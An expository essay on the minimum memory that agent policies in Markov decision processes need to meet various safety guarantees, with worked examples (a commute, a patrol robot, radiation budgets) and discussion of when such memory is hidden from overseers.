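# Do stronger safety guarantees force agents to carry more hidden internal state?

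## Policies, memory and constraints

A policy is a rule that picks an agent's next action from what the agent has seen so far. Engineers design policies for robots and power plants. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and reward, produces policies for game players and software agents. Some policies need only the present situation, but others need a record of the past, and the size of that record depends in part on what the designer wants the policy to guarantee.

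Researchers in control theory and formal verification (mathematically proving that a system meets its specification) have worked out the smallest record an agent must keep to meet many kinds of guarantee. It can be one bit, a running total or a clock, and for some guarantees no finite record is enough. These proofs concern idealised models, and it is less clear how far they apply to neural networks trained as agents, or whether the record has to be hidden from the people overseeing the agent.

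### A commute as a Markov decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state that depends only on the current state and action.

*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) uses an employee's trip from home to work as its running example. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. Driving takes 33 minutes on average, but one day in ten the traffic is heavy and the trip takes 71. The train takes 37 minutes if it comes at once, which happens nine times in ten. If it is late, the employee can go home and choose again, or wait three more minutes for another nine-in-ten chance that it arrives. The train can be delayed any number of times.

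A run is one complete sequence of states and actions, such as home, station, delay, wait, train, work. A policy (called a "strategy" in the verification literature) maps each unfinished run to a next action, or to probabilities over actions. A constraint is a requirement on the runs that a policy can produce. In this example, the employee must reach work within 60 minutes whatever happens. Other constraints only have to hold on average or with high probability.

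An employee who wants the shortest average journey and has no deadline should drive every day, which requires no memory. With the 60-minute rule, driving is excluded because it takes 71 minutes on some days, and so is waiting for the train however long it takes. Cycling takes 45 minutes, so it meets the rule. Randour and colleagues give a better policy, which is to go to the station and, after three delays in a row, go home and cycle. Its worst case is 58 minutes and its average is about 37.3 minutes.

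No policy without a record can match that. Such a policy makes the same choice, or chooses with the same probabilities, every time the employee is at home. If it ever picks the station, some runs never end, because the employee waits for a train that never comes or keeps going home and setting off for the station again. If it ever picks the car, some runs take 71 minutes, so only the bicycle is left. The better policy avoids this problem by counting delays from zero to three. The count determines whether the employee waits at the station, and at home it shows whether the employee is setting out for the first time or has already given up on the train.

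### Memory as a machine

To measure how much a policy remembers, theorists usually write it as a Mealy machine, a device that reads one input at a time and answers each with an output. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, gives it four parts:

- a set of memory states;
- a starting memory state;
- an acting rule, which takes the memory state and the present position and returns the next action;
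- an update rule, which takes the memory state and the move just made and returns the next memory state.

A policy with m memory states carries about log₂ m bits of memory. If m is 1, it carries zero bits and is memoryless, meaning its choice depends only on the present state.

The machine is at its smallest in a patrol robot that must keep visiting rooms A and B forever and always leaves for either room from the same corridor. Randour draws the same problem as an abstract graph. Roboticists also set missions of this type. *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2011) presents a method for persistent tasks such as visiting three regions in turn, infinitely often.

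A deterministic memoryless policy always takes the same action in the corridor, because the corridor is a single state. If that action is "enter A", the robot alternates between the corridor and room A and never visits room B. The same problem arises with the rooms swapped if the action is "enter B", so every deterministic memoryless policy fails.

Two memory states are enough. Call them "A due" and "B due", and start in "A due":

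| Memory state | In the corridor | In room A | In room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A due | enter A; keep "A due" | go back to the corridor; switch to "B due" | go back to the corridor; keep "A due" |
| B due | enter B; keep "B due" | go back to the corridor; keep "B due" | go back to the corridor; switch to "A due" |

The run now repeats corridor, A, corridor, B every four moves. A deterministic policy fails with one memory state and succeeds with two, so it needs exactly one bit. It would need no memory if only one of the rooms were required, so the bit comes from combining the two requirements. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) describes the general pattern: for many classical specifications with one objective, some optimal strategy uses neither memory nor randomness, while the best trade-offs among several objectives may need both.

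The robot can toss a coin instead of storing the bit if the mission only has to be met with probability one. If it tosses a fair coin each time it is in the corridor, the chance that it misses room B n times in a row is 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. It therefore keeps visiting both rooms with probability one. Runs that never reach room B still exist, though their total probability is zero, so a designer who wants the mission met on every run has to supply the bit.

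With deadlines, even the second designer can need the bit again. *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Kůr, Musil and Řehák, 2025) studies a guard facing an attacker who can watch and choose when to strike. One of its maps has a target at each end and a single location between them, and an attack takes four time units. The best memoryless policy is to toss a fair coin in the middle to choose the next target. The best policy overall is to alternate between the targets, which takes two memory states in the middle. Suppose each move takes one unit, and the attacker strikes A just as the guard leaves the middle for B. The attack succeeds half the time against the coin-tossing guard, who gets back to A in time only if the next toss picks A. It always fails against the alternating guard, who is certain to visit A next after B.

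Other missions need more memory. With three targets around a hub and attacks that take six time units, Kůr and colleagues send the guard to each target in turn, which takes three memory states at the hub. If one target is more urgent, with attacks that take four units while attacks on the other two take eight, the guard has to return to it between visits to the others. The same map then needs four memory states at the hub and two at the urgent target.

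### Counters and unbounded memory

Some guarantees require infinitely many memory states, and theorists then ask what kind of infinite memory is enough. *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives* (Mayr and Munday, 2022) distinguishes several types of memory. A finite-memory policy has a fixed number of memory states and can use them in any way. A step counter holds only the number of steps taken so far. A reward counter (or cost counter) holds only the sum of the rewards or costs received so far. General unbounded memory can hold the entire history.

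Mayr and Munday call the counters very restricted because the policy has no control over what goes into them. A step counter takes infinitely many values, but the policy cannot use it to store even one bit of its choice. In the patrol, a step counter is enough because the robot is in the corridor at every even step, so it can enter A at steps 0, 4 and 8 and B at steps 2, 6 and 10. But if a jammed door can delay the robot for a random time, the robot can no longer tell from the step number which room it visited last. A step counter therefore cannot always replace finite memory. Finite memory cannot replace an unbounded counter either. Theorists sometimes combine the two, using a step counter plus a few bits that the policy controls.

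*Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, a post from the Dovetail Research Fellowship, adapts a classical test from automata theory to find the fewest memory states a behaviour needs. Two histories belong to the same class if the agent's later actions are the same after both whenever the same observations follow. A machine must be in different memory states after histories from different classes, since one memory state followed by the same observations always gives the same actions. One memory state per class is also enough, so the smallest possible number of memory states is the number of classes. If a deterministic behaviour gives one action per observation without looking ahead, a finite machine can carry it out exactly when the number of classes is finite.

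One of the post's examples, an agent that outputs 1 exactly when the number of 1s it has seen is a perfect square, fails the test. The gaps between consecutive squares keep growing, so for any two counts m < n, some square s² above m is more than n − m below the next square. After s² − m more 1s, the first count is a square and the second is not. So any two counts are in different classes, and no finite machine has enough memory states.

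The post also separates what an agent does from what a specification permits. The patrol mission permits infinitely many behaviours. One of them visits A once, then B, then A twice, then B, then A three times, and so on, which no finite machine can produce. The memory the mission requires is only the amount needed for the least demanding behaviour that satisfies it, which is one bit.

### Why designers want small policies

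Randour reports a general consensus that simple strategies are better in controller synthesis, the automatic construction of policies from specifications, because the resulting controllers are easier to conceive and cheaper to produce and maintain. Simple strategies also tend to be easier to explain. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* that small devices have little memory to spare. They are also wary of replacing memory with random choices, because engineers struggle to debug a controller whose behaviour they cannot reproduce, and a manufacturer wants every unit of a product to have the same design.

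Synthesis tools often output a policy as a huge table, sometimes with millions of rows, and Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, observe that even domain experts cannot understand one. Engineers are reluctant to use a controller they cannot understand, because they cannot sensibly maintain or certify it, and the law may come to require an explanation where AI techniques are involved. Even a memoryless policy can take the form of such a table, so having few memory states does not guarantee that a policy is readable.

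### Required, internal and hidden state

The mission determines how much memory is required, but not where it is stored. The patrol robot could keep its bit on a chip, or it could turn a sign on the corridor wall each time it leaves a room and read the sign before choosing the next room. If the sign counts as part of the state that the robot sees, the robot's own policy is memoryless. Adding the record to the state in this way is called state augmentation. *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later* (2022) pairs each position with a memory state, and a memoryless strategy on the pairs behaves exactly like a strategy with memory on the original map. The commuter can do the same with a watch, since the minutes since leaving home show how many delays there have been.

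Learning agents can use outside records too. *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling) describes a cart that shuttles between a loading and an unloading point and cannot see whether it is loaded. One external bit, which the cart can set, clear and read, solves the problem. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) reports on agents trained to find a goal on a grid. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action and a view of the shortest path marked on the ground earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no visible path.

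A record inside the agent is internal, but it is hidden only if it influences the agent's actions and an overseer cannot read it from the agent's inputs, outputs or open records. The patrol bit is not hidden from anyone who saw which room the robot left last. More generally, the memory of a deterministic machine is a function of its history, so an overseer who has the machine's rules and a log of its inputs can replay the log to recover the memory state. Kůr and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker observes the guard's memory value as well as its location. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, aim to make such memory legible by presenting a policy as a Mealy machine that switches among decision trees, each describing a simple memoryless part of the behaviour.

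An internal record becomes hidden when an overseer cannot reconstruct it by replaying the agent's history. The overseer may have no log of that history. The update rules may be encoded in the trained weights of a neural network, where nobody can yet read them. Or the updates may be partly random, so the same history can lead to different memory states. None of these obstacles follows from the number of bits a mission requires.

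### The question in exact form

For a given MDP and constraint, the required memory is the smallest number of memory states among the policies that meet the constraint. If the designer also wants the best average result, it is the smallest number among the policies that achieve the best average while meeting the constraint. The statement that stronger safety guarantees force agents to carry more hidden internal state then combines three claims: a stricter constraint raises the required memory, the extra memory has to be inside the agent, and an overseer cannot read it there. Each claim can be false even when the ones before it are true.

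If a policy only has to meet the constraint, part of the first claim is trivial. One constraint is stricter than another if every policy that meets the first also meets the second. The memory needed for the stricter constraint is then a minimum over a subset of the policies that meet the laxer one, so it cannot be lower. Tightening a constraint on a given MDP therefore never reduces the required memory, as long as some policy still meets it. A proof is needed to show whether the required memory increases, and by how much.

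When average results also count, tightening a guarantee can first raise and then lower the amount of memory required. Suppose the employee wants the shortest average journey that is certain to meet a deadline. With 71 minutes or more, the employee drives and needs no record. With 60 minutes, the employee tries the train and counts the delays. With 45 minutes, a failed trip to the station leaves no time for the bicycle, so the employee cycles every day and needs no record.

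## What makes one guarantee stronger than another

A designer can tighten a guarantee by shortening the deadline, or by keeping the commuter's 60-minute limit and changing how reliably it must hold. The limit might have to hold on nineteen days in twenty, with probability one, or on every possible day. Greater reliability sometimes requires more memory, sometimes doesn't change how much is needed, and sometimes removes a need for memory that a weaker guarantee created.

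### From averages to every possible run

Five kinds of guarantee recur in the literature. In the table, φ stands for whatever a run has to satisfy.

| Guarantee | What it requires | Example from the commute |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The average cost over all runs stays within a budget | An average trip of at most 40 minutes; driving achieves it |
| Chance | φ holds with at least a stated probability | Work within 60 minutes on 90% of days; driving achieves it |
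| Limit-sure | For every ε > 0, some policy satisfies φ with probability at least 1 − ε | Arriving by train, for an employee who must never wait forever |
| Almost-sure | φ holds with probability one | Reaching work eventually; waiting for the train however long it takes achieves it |
| Sure | φ holds on every run the policy permits | Work within 60 minutes, whatever happens; cycling achieves it |

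A limit-sure guarantee describes a family of policies. An employee who gives up on the train after n failed chances, and then cycles, arrives by train with probability 1 − 1/10ⁿ. Increasing n brings this probability arbitrarily close to one. No policy reaches one, because the employee would have to be willing to wait for the train forever, and might then never get to work. A larger n also requires a longer count, so limit-sure policies can need more memory than almost-sure ones.

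*Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) handles sure guarantees by ignoring the probabilities and treating chance as an opponent who may pick any possible outcome. A sure guarantee therefore implies an almost-sure one, which implies a chance constraint at 99%, which implies one at 95%.

Expectation constraints have no fixed place in this order. Suppose a constraint limits the average number of steps a robot spends in unsafe states per run. If that average is at most 0.05, the chance of any unsafe step in a run is at most 5%, because every run that goes wrong adds at least one step to the count. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) use this inequality in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* to show that a limit on the average can replace a limit on the chance.

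The converse does not hold. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) compares two policies over three steps. One policy has a 10% chance of failing, and when it fails, all three steps are unsafe. The other has a 20% chance of failing, but only at the last step. The first therefore averages 0.3 unsafe steps and the second 0.2. A cap of 0.25 on the average rejects the first policy, even though it is less likely to fail, while a 15% cap on the chance of failure rejects the second. When both caps are zero, they reject the same policies, because an average of zero unsafe steps means that the chance of any unsafe step is zero.

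The strength of a chance constraint also depends on the period it covers. A 1% limit on the risk of violation at each step permits a 63% chance of at least one violation over 100 independent steps. A joint chance constraint limits the risk over the whole run, which Schmid and colleagues consider more meaningful for tasks of finite length.

### Other ways to tighten a guarantee

A guarantee becomes stronger when its budget shrinks, such as from 60 minutes to 45 or from a 5% risk to 1%. If the budget limits a running total, the policy may have to keep that total in a counter. A guarantee also becomes stronger when its target becomes exact. For example, a designer might require the best average instead of accepting any policy within a minute of it.

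A guarantee can also combine more than one requirement, as when the patrol robot had to visit room B as well as room A. The second requirement took one extra bit of memory, but some combinations need far more. *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018) gives an MDP in which a policy can meet one sure and one almost-sure requirement together, but only with infinite memory.

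A guarantee is also stronger if it must hold across several environments or against an opponent. Randour reports that for some objectives, finite memory is enough whenever one player acts alone, but infinite memory is necessary when two players oppose each other. Moving from an almost-sure guarantee to a sure one is a change of this kind, because it replaces chance with an opponent.

### The coin and the bit

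The patrol robot can toss a coin in the corridor instead of storing its bit, but that gives only the almost-sure guarantee. Whatever the coin's bias, the robot could pick the same room every time, so the sure guarantee requires the bit.

How much is the bit worth in practice? In a million tosses of a fair coin, the longest streak of one side is typically about 20, so the coin-tossing robot will at some point leave a room unvisited for about 20 trips in a row. The robot with the bit never misses a room twice running. (The sure guarantee by itself sets no such limit. It only demands that the visits never stop, and the alternating policy happens to do better.)

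Random choices can also replace memory in any upward-closed mission, meaning one that extra visits cannot spoil. *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree* (2009) cites a theorem that if some policy achieves such a mission with probability one, a memoryless policy with random choices does too, even when an opponent controls some of the moves.

Randomness cannot always replace memory, though. *Strategy Synthesis for Multi-dimensional Quantitative Objectives* (2012) shows that it can replace finite memory when an agent acting alone has to keep several long-run averages above their targets, but not always when the agent faces an opponent. It also cannot always replace memory when the agent has to keep several energy levels from ever falling below zero, because an unlucky streak can use up the energy after finitely many steps, and a finite streak has positive probability.

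In the patrol example too, a designer who forbids random choices rules out the policy that needs no memory. The robot's moves in the building are deterministic, so a deterministic policy produces exactly one run, and meeting the mission with probability one means meeting it on every run. Both guarantees then require the bit of memory, so the sure guarantee needs extra memory only if the weaker one may use random choices.

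### The ordering result

Within one MDP, tightening a guarantee never lowers the required memory, because every policy that meets the stricter guarantee also meets the laxer one. This assumes that both guarantees allow random choices or neither does. Wachi and colleagues use the same containment between policy sets to define when one safety constraint is a conservative approximation of another. So a sure guarantee needs at least as much memory as an almost-sure one, and a 99% guarantee needs at least as much as a 95% one. If an almost-sure policy exists, a limit-sure guarantee needs no more memory than an almost-sure one, because the same policy also achieves every probability below one. If no almost-sure policy exists, the two guarantees can't be compared this way.

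This result is weak and not really about memory, since the same argument applies to lines of code or the price of the robot. It also gives no reason to expect an increase.

Sometimes a stronger guarantee raises the worst-case memory requirement by at most one state. Gaba tabulates memory bounds for window objectives, which require that, from some time on, the average payoff measured from any moment reaches a target within ℓ steps. For both the sure and almost-sure versions, ℓ memory states are always enough, and some MDPs need at least ℓ − 1.

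### Comparing worst cases across environments

Theorists usually report memory requirements as worst cases. For each MDP in which some policy meets the guarantee, they find the least memory needed to meet it, then take the largest of these figures. A stricter guarantee can be met in fewer MDPs, and the MDPs where it can't be met may be the ones that needed the most memory.

For window objectives, the worst-case memory requirement rises and then falls as the guarantee gets stricter. The laxest version requires only that some finite window length works, without specifying which, and Gaba lists it as memoryless, meaning one memory state is enough. Specifying the length makes the guarantee stricter, and shorter windows are stricter still. For a window of 100 steps, some MDPs need at least 99 memory states. Ten states are always enough for a window of 10 steps, and one is enough for a window of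 one step.

The ordering result holds inside each MDP, so none of this contradicts it. In an MDP where achieving a 100-step window requires 99 memory states, no policy can achieve a 10-step window. If one could, some policy with only ten memory states would achieve it, and that policy would also achieve the 100-step window with fewer than 99 states.

Worst-case memory needs can also fall as the guarantee gets stronger. *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (Doyen, Massart and Shirmohammadi, 2013) studies policies that make probability accumulate in a single state. This is like gathering a huge fleet of identical robots at one dock when they all follow the same policy but chance sends them along different routes. Sure policies, which give the strongest guarantee, may need exponentially many memory states but never more. Almost-sure policies need infinite memory in general, and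 limit-sure policies need unbounded memory.

*The Complexity of Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2016) finds a similar reversal when the fleet has to gather repeatedly. The sure version requires the whole fleet to be at the dock at infinitely many moments, and exponential memory is enough. The almost-sure version only requires the share at the dock to keep coming arbitrarily close to 100%, yet it can require infinite memory. In any MDP where it does, the sure version must be unattainable. Otherwise, a finite-memory policy would achieve the sure version and, by the ordering result, the almost-sure version too.

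So a table of worst cases can show that the sure guarantee needs less memory, even if it doesn't need less in any environment where a designer could choose between the two guarantees.

### Avoiding bad states needs no memory

The most familiar safety guarantee is to keep out of a fixed set of bad states. Even the sure version needs no memory, provided that the agent can see which state it is in. A short procedure finds the policy:

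1. Remove the bad states.
2. Remove every remaining state in which each available action has some chance of leading to a removed state.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.
4. In each state that is left, allow only the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in the states that are left.

The procedure stops because the MDP has finitely many states. Every surviving state has at least one allowed action, because step 2 removes any state without one. An agent that starts in a surviving state and always takes an allowed action therefore stays among the surviving states on every run. It needs only the current state to determine which actions are allowed.

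Suppose a cleaning robot must never fall down the stairs. The procedure first removes the stairs. It then removes the polished landing next to them, because every move there carries a 10% chance of sliding down. Next it removes a gallery whose only exit is onto the landing. It keeps the hall, which opens onto both the gallery and the kitchen, but the robot can no longer choose to enter the gallery.

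No policy can guarantee safety from a removed state, however much it remembers. If the procedure removes a state k rounds after the bad states, and p is the smallest transition probability in the MDP, then every policy has at least a pᵏ chance of reaching a bad state from there within k steps. In the gallery the chance is at least 10%. So if the risk from a state can be made arbitrarily small, some policy can eliminate it. Limit-sure, almost-sure and sure guarantees therefore coincide for this kind of safety, and memoryless policies suffice for all three.

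A looser limit on the risk doesn't create a need for memory either, if safety is the only concern. *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Akshay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) restates the textbook result that deterministic memoryless policies are enough for safety objectives defined on states. If any policy keeps the lifetime risk below 5%, the safest memoryless policy does too.

The argument depends on the bad set being a set of states. Akshay and colleagues also consider safety for the whole probability distribution over states, where the aim is to keep the distribution concentrated, as measured by low entropy. In one of their examples, every memoryless policy, even a randomized one, lets the entropy reach at least 0.77 at some step. Alternating between two actions keeps it at or below 0.73, but requires one bit of memory to record whether the step number is odd or even.

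### A 5% limit against a 0% limit

The agent needs memory again when it has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping risk within a limit. For example, suppose a robot is crossing a park where the flower beds are the bad states. At the gate it can take a gravel path, which is safe, or a muddy path, which earns 1 point but has a 5% chance of making it skid into a bed. Both paths lead to the same fountain. From there the robot can cut across another bed and earn 10 points, or go around it and earn none.

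| Limit on the chance of ever entering a bed | Best policy | Average points | Best average without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Muddy path, then always cut across | 11 | 11 |
| 5% | Muddy path, then cut across only after a skid | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1% | Muddy path one time in five, then cut across only after a skid | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0% | Gravel path, then go round | 0 | 0 |

With a 5% limit, the muddy path uses up the whole limit. If the robot skids, that run already counts as a violation, and entering a second bed doesn't add another. So the robot may as well cut across and collect the 10 points, which raises the average by half a point.

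No policy can average more than 1.5 points. The path earns at most 1 point, and at most 5% of runs can collect the 10 points, because every run that collects them has entered a bed. To reach 1.5, the robot must always take the muddy path and cut across exactly when it has skidded. The fountain is the same state whether or not the robot skidded, so the policy has to remember the skid. Without memory, a robot that always takes the muddy path can never cut across without exceeding the 5% limit, so it averages 1 point. If it avoids the muddy path and saves the 5% allowance for the fountain, it averages only half a point.

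With a 0% limit, the robot cannot take the muddy path. A bit recording whether it has entered a bed would be "no" at every step of every permitted run, so it could not affect any decision. More generally, at 0% the removal procedure turns the constraint into a shorter list of allowed actions, leaving an ordinary reward problem in which the agent doesn't need to keep a record of past violations.

For any limit above zero and up to 5%, the robot with the bit earns 50% more than the best robot without it. The bit becomes unnecessary only when the limit is exactly zero. The ordering result does not apply, because the best policy under the 0% limit also meets the 5% limit but is not the best policy under it.

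Schmid and colleagues show that one such bit, along with the current state and step number, is enough in general for tasks of fixed length. The bit starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 when the system leaves the safe set. Their method gives the policy a bonus λ if the bit is still 1 at the end, and searches for the smallest λ that makes the policy safe enough. Once the bit is 0, the bonus is no longer available, so the policy only minimises cost. The optimal policy may also have to choose randomly between two deterministic policies at the start.

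The test used a simulated vehicle whose cost rises with its distance from a central point, with a required safety of 90%. The policy with the bit had an average cost of 7260, compared with 7580 for an earlier method that has no such bit and adds a penalty for every unsafe step. The vehicle without the bit left the forbidden area quickly whenever it entered, while the vehicle with the bit continued through it because leaving early no longer had any benefit.

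In the second vehicle example, the forbidden area covers the lowest-cost positions, and the gap is much larger when the safety requirement is lax. At a required safety of 60%, the cost was 5822 without the bit and 4122 with it. The older method's disadvantage shrinks towards zero as the safety level approaches 100%, if that level is attainable, which fits the park example.

Recording a violation does not always take an extra bit. If the violation is irreversible, as when a drone crashes, the present state already shows it. Schmid and colleagues also simulate a fishery that has to keep its stock above 13 units. A stock below that level almost never recovers, so the current fish count reveals nearly everything the bit would. An overseer can also easily reconstruct the bit from a log of the visited states alone.

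Schmid and colleagues call such policies potentially "controversial" because they can violate the safety constraint on purpose when safe actions have a high cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem in a simulated delivery robot that must reach its target safely at least 60% of the time. Under the standard formulation, the robot often gives up near the start, which keeps the cost low, and takes a cautious route on the other runs. In one obstacle course, the average cost was 0.73 for failed runs and 9.21 for successful ones.

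Their alternative ignores the cost of failed runs, so giving up doesn't reduce the cost. On the same course, the average cost of a successful run fell to 7.04, and the remaining failures came from risky manoeuvres. But this version uses more memory, because the policy tracks the accumulated cost as well as the robot's position. The controller software updates the accumulated cost at each step. In the experiments it had 225 possible levels, which takes nearly eight bits.

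## Budgets kept on average and budgets never exceeded

A robot can see whether it is about to enter a flower bed, but it can't tell from its position how much fuel it has burned or how much radiation it has absorbed, because these totals build up over a run. A limit on a total may therefore require a counter, depending partly on whether the limit applies to the average across runs or to every run.

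### Two limits on the same total

A constrained MDP is an MDP in which actions have costs as well as rewards, and a budget B limits the total cost. Let H be the number of steps in a run and c_h the cost at step h. An expectation constraint limits the average total:

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H] ≤ B

An anytime constraint limits the running total at every step, with probability one:

P[c₁ + … + c_t ≤ B for every t from 1 to H] = 1

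In both cases, the designer wants the policy with the highest average reward among those that meet the constraint. An anytime constraint is stricter than an expectation constraint with the same budget B, because if practically every run stays within B, the average does too.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) was the first formal study of budgets that must never be exceeded. In one of its examples, a car's fuel consumption is the cost, its tank capacity is the budget, and refuelling counts as a negative cost. The car cannot run on fuel it will buy later, so the limit has to hold at every step. If costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so checking it at the end of the run is enough.

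### Why an average budget needs no cost record

Eitan Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) gives the standard result for constraints on expected cost. If any policy meets the constraint, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and the step number. That policy may need to be randomized, but it requires no record of past costs.

To see why, we can take any policy, however much memory it uses, and build a memoryless copy. The copy ignores the past and picks actions at random, with the same frequencies as the original policy when it is in the same state at the same step.

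Both policies start in the same state. If they have the same probability of being in each state at step h, they also have the same probability of taking each action there. Since the next state depends only on the present state and action, they then have the same probability of being in each state at step h + 1. By induction, they match at every step. The average total cost is the sum, over all steps, states and actions, of each combination's probability times its average cost. So both policies have the same average total cost and, for the same reason, the same average total reward.

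The forgetful copy does not reproduce the connection between events at different steps. If the original takes a risk only on runs that have used little of the budget so far, the copy takes the risk just as often, but sometimes on runs that have already used a lot. The average stays the same, but some runs can go over the budget.

### An example with two steps

Suppose an inspection robot in a nuclear plant has a radiation budget of 1 unit. It first passes through a corridor, where it absorbs either 0 units or 1 unit with equal probability. The corridor leads to a reactor room. Entering the room adds 1 unit and earns 10 points, while turning back adds and earns nothing.

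Under an expectation constraint, the corridor uses half a unit on average, so the robot can enter the room half the time and earn 5 points on average. On a quarter of runs, though, it absorbs a unit in the corridor and still enters the room, reaching twice the budget.

Under an anytime constraint, a robot without a counter can never enter. It reaches the door in the same state whatever happened in the corridor, so if it enters with probability p, it exceeds the budget with probability p/2. A robot with a counter enters exactly when its total is 0, which happens half the time.

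| Policy at the door | Average points | Average dose | Chance of exceeding the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin | 5 | 1 | 25% |
| Always turn back | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Enter only if the total is 0 | 5 | 1 | 0% |

The coin-tossing policy is the forgetful copy of the policy with the counter, so their averages agree. With the counter, the robot takes the same number of risks on average, but takes none on runs where the corridor has already used up the budget.

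If the room is worth x points instead of 10, the counter is worth x/2, which can be arbitrarily large. McMahan and Zhu prove a general version as their Proposition 1. For any step except the last, they make the cost random and offer the large reward immediately afterwards. A policy that records everything except that one cost earns nothing, while the best policy earns x/2.

Lowering the average budget cannot replace the counter. To keep the coin-tossing robot from ever exceeding one unit, the designer would have to lower its average budget to half a unit, and the robot would then never enter the room.

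An average can also hide rare but very large overruns. Suppose the corridor delivers 50 units one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise. Its average is still half a unit, so the robot may still enter half the time, but one run in 200 then ends with 51 units. This case does not show that the robot needs a counter, however, because no policy could keep it within one unit.

### Putting the running total into the state

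McMahan and Zhu solve the anytime problem by state augmentation, pairing each state with the running total:

1. Start with the starting state and a total of 0.
2. For each pair the agent can reach, allow an action only if the total would stay within B whatever cost the action turned out to have.
3. For each allowed action, add every pair of next state and new total that could result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the end of the run.
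5. Work backwards from the last step. For each pair, choose the allowed action with the highest average reward from there on.

In the reactor example, the robot can reach the door with a total of 0 or 1. It may turn back in either case, but it may enter only if the total is 0. Working backwards, being at the door is worth 10 points with a total of 0 and nothing with a total of 1, so the start is worth 5.

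Step 2 checks only one action ahead, so it can allow an action that leads to a dead end. For example, a robot might use its last unit of budget entering a room whose only exit requires another. The pair at the exit has no allowed actions, so step 5 gives it a value of minus infinity, and the final policy avoids every action that could lead there. Dead ends can't occur if every state has an action that uses no budget.

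The method excludes no policy that meets the constraint, because any policy that takes a disallowed action has some chance of exceeding the budget. The total is also the only part of the cost history that matters, because two histories that reach the same state at the same step with the same total leave the same budget and the same chances of future reward. The enlarged MDP has no separate constraint, so any standard MDP method can solve it.

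The best policy also never has to choose at random. If a policy meets the anytime constraint but sometimes randomizes, we can replace the random choice after each history with whichever of its possible actions has the highest average reward from there on. The new policy produces only runs that the old one could have produced, so it never exceeds the budget, and its average reward is at least as high.

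The same replacement can break an expectation constraint. The coin-tossing robot would always enter the room, and its average dose would rise from 1 unit to 1.5. The robot can earn its 5 points with either a coin or a counter when the budget applies on average, but only with the counter when it must never exceed the budget.

### Staying within one budget, or two

The robot needs the counter only to earn points, because it could meet the anytime constraint without it by always turning back. The same is true for any single budget when each action has finitely many possible costs.

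The most cautious action at each state and step is the one that keeps the highest later running total as low as possible in the worst case. The current total raises every later total by the same amount, so it does not affect which action is most cautious. A policy that always takes the most cautious action therefore depends only on the state and the step number. If this policy can exceed the budget, every policy can.

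With two budgets, safety alone can require memory. Suppose the robot may absorb at most one unit of radiation and one unit of heat. The corridor adds one unit of one or the other, with equal chance. The robot must then leave through a radioactive exit or a hot exit, each of which adds one unit of its kind. To stay within both limits, it must take the exit with the hazard it didn't meet in the corridor, so it needs one bit of memory to record which hazard it met.

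A robot without that bit exceeds one of the limits on half of its runs, however it chooses. But if it tosses a fair coin to choose, it averages one unit of radiation and one of heat, which meets both average budgets. In this example, moving from expectation constraints to anytime constraints raises the required memory from zero bits to one, even though the robot has no reward to earn.

### How the counter changes with the budget

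If costs are non-negative whole numbers, a running total that stays within a budget of B can only be a whole number from 0 to B. A budget of 10 therefore needs at most 11 counter values, and a budget of 0 needs only one.

With a budget of 10 units of exposure, a robot can need to remember which of 11  possible totals, from 0 to 10, it has already absorbed. Suppose the inspection robot chooses a route numbered from 0 to 10. Route n earns 2n points and exposes the robot to a whole number of units from 0 to n, all equally likely. Every route leads to the same control room, where the robot can stay for any whole number of minutes up to 10. Each minute there earns one point and adds one unit of exposure.

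With a budget of 10, the best policy takes route 10 and then uses the rest of the budget in the control room. Each of the 11 possible totals requires a different length of stay, so the policy needs 11 memory states.

| Budget | Memory states in the best policy | Average points | Best average without a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 15 | 6 | 28.6 | 25 |
| 10 | 11 | 25 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 12.5 | 10 |
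| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The robot cannot exceed a budget of 20, so it doesn't need to count its dose. At 15, it can stay the full 10 minutes after any dose from 0 to 5, so those six totals can share a memory state. Below 10, a tighter budget leaves fewer possible totals. Switching from an average budget to an anytime one can make a counter necessary, but tightening the anytime budget can then shrink the counter until the robot no longer needs one.

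### Policies that are hard to find

Computing the best policy can be much harder than carrying it out. McMahan and Zhu show that the anytime problem includes the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. At each step, the agent takes or leaves one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. The anytime problem is therefore NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no chance events. No known algorithm efficiently solves every case of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

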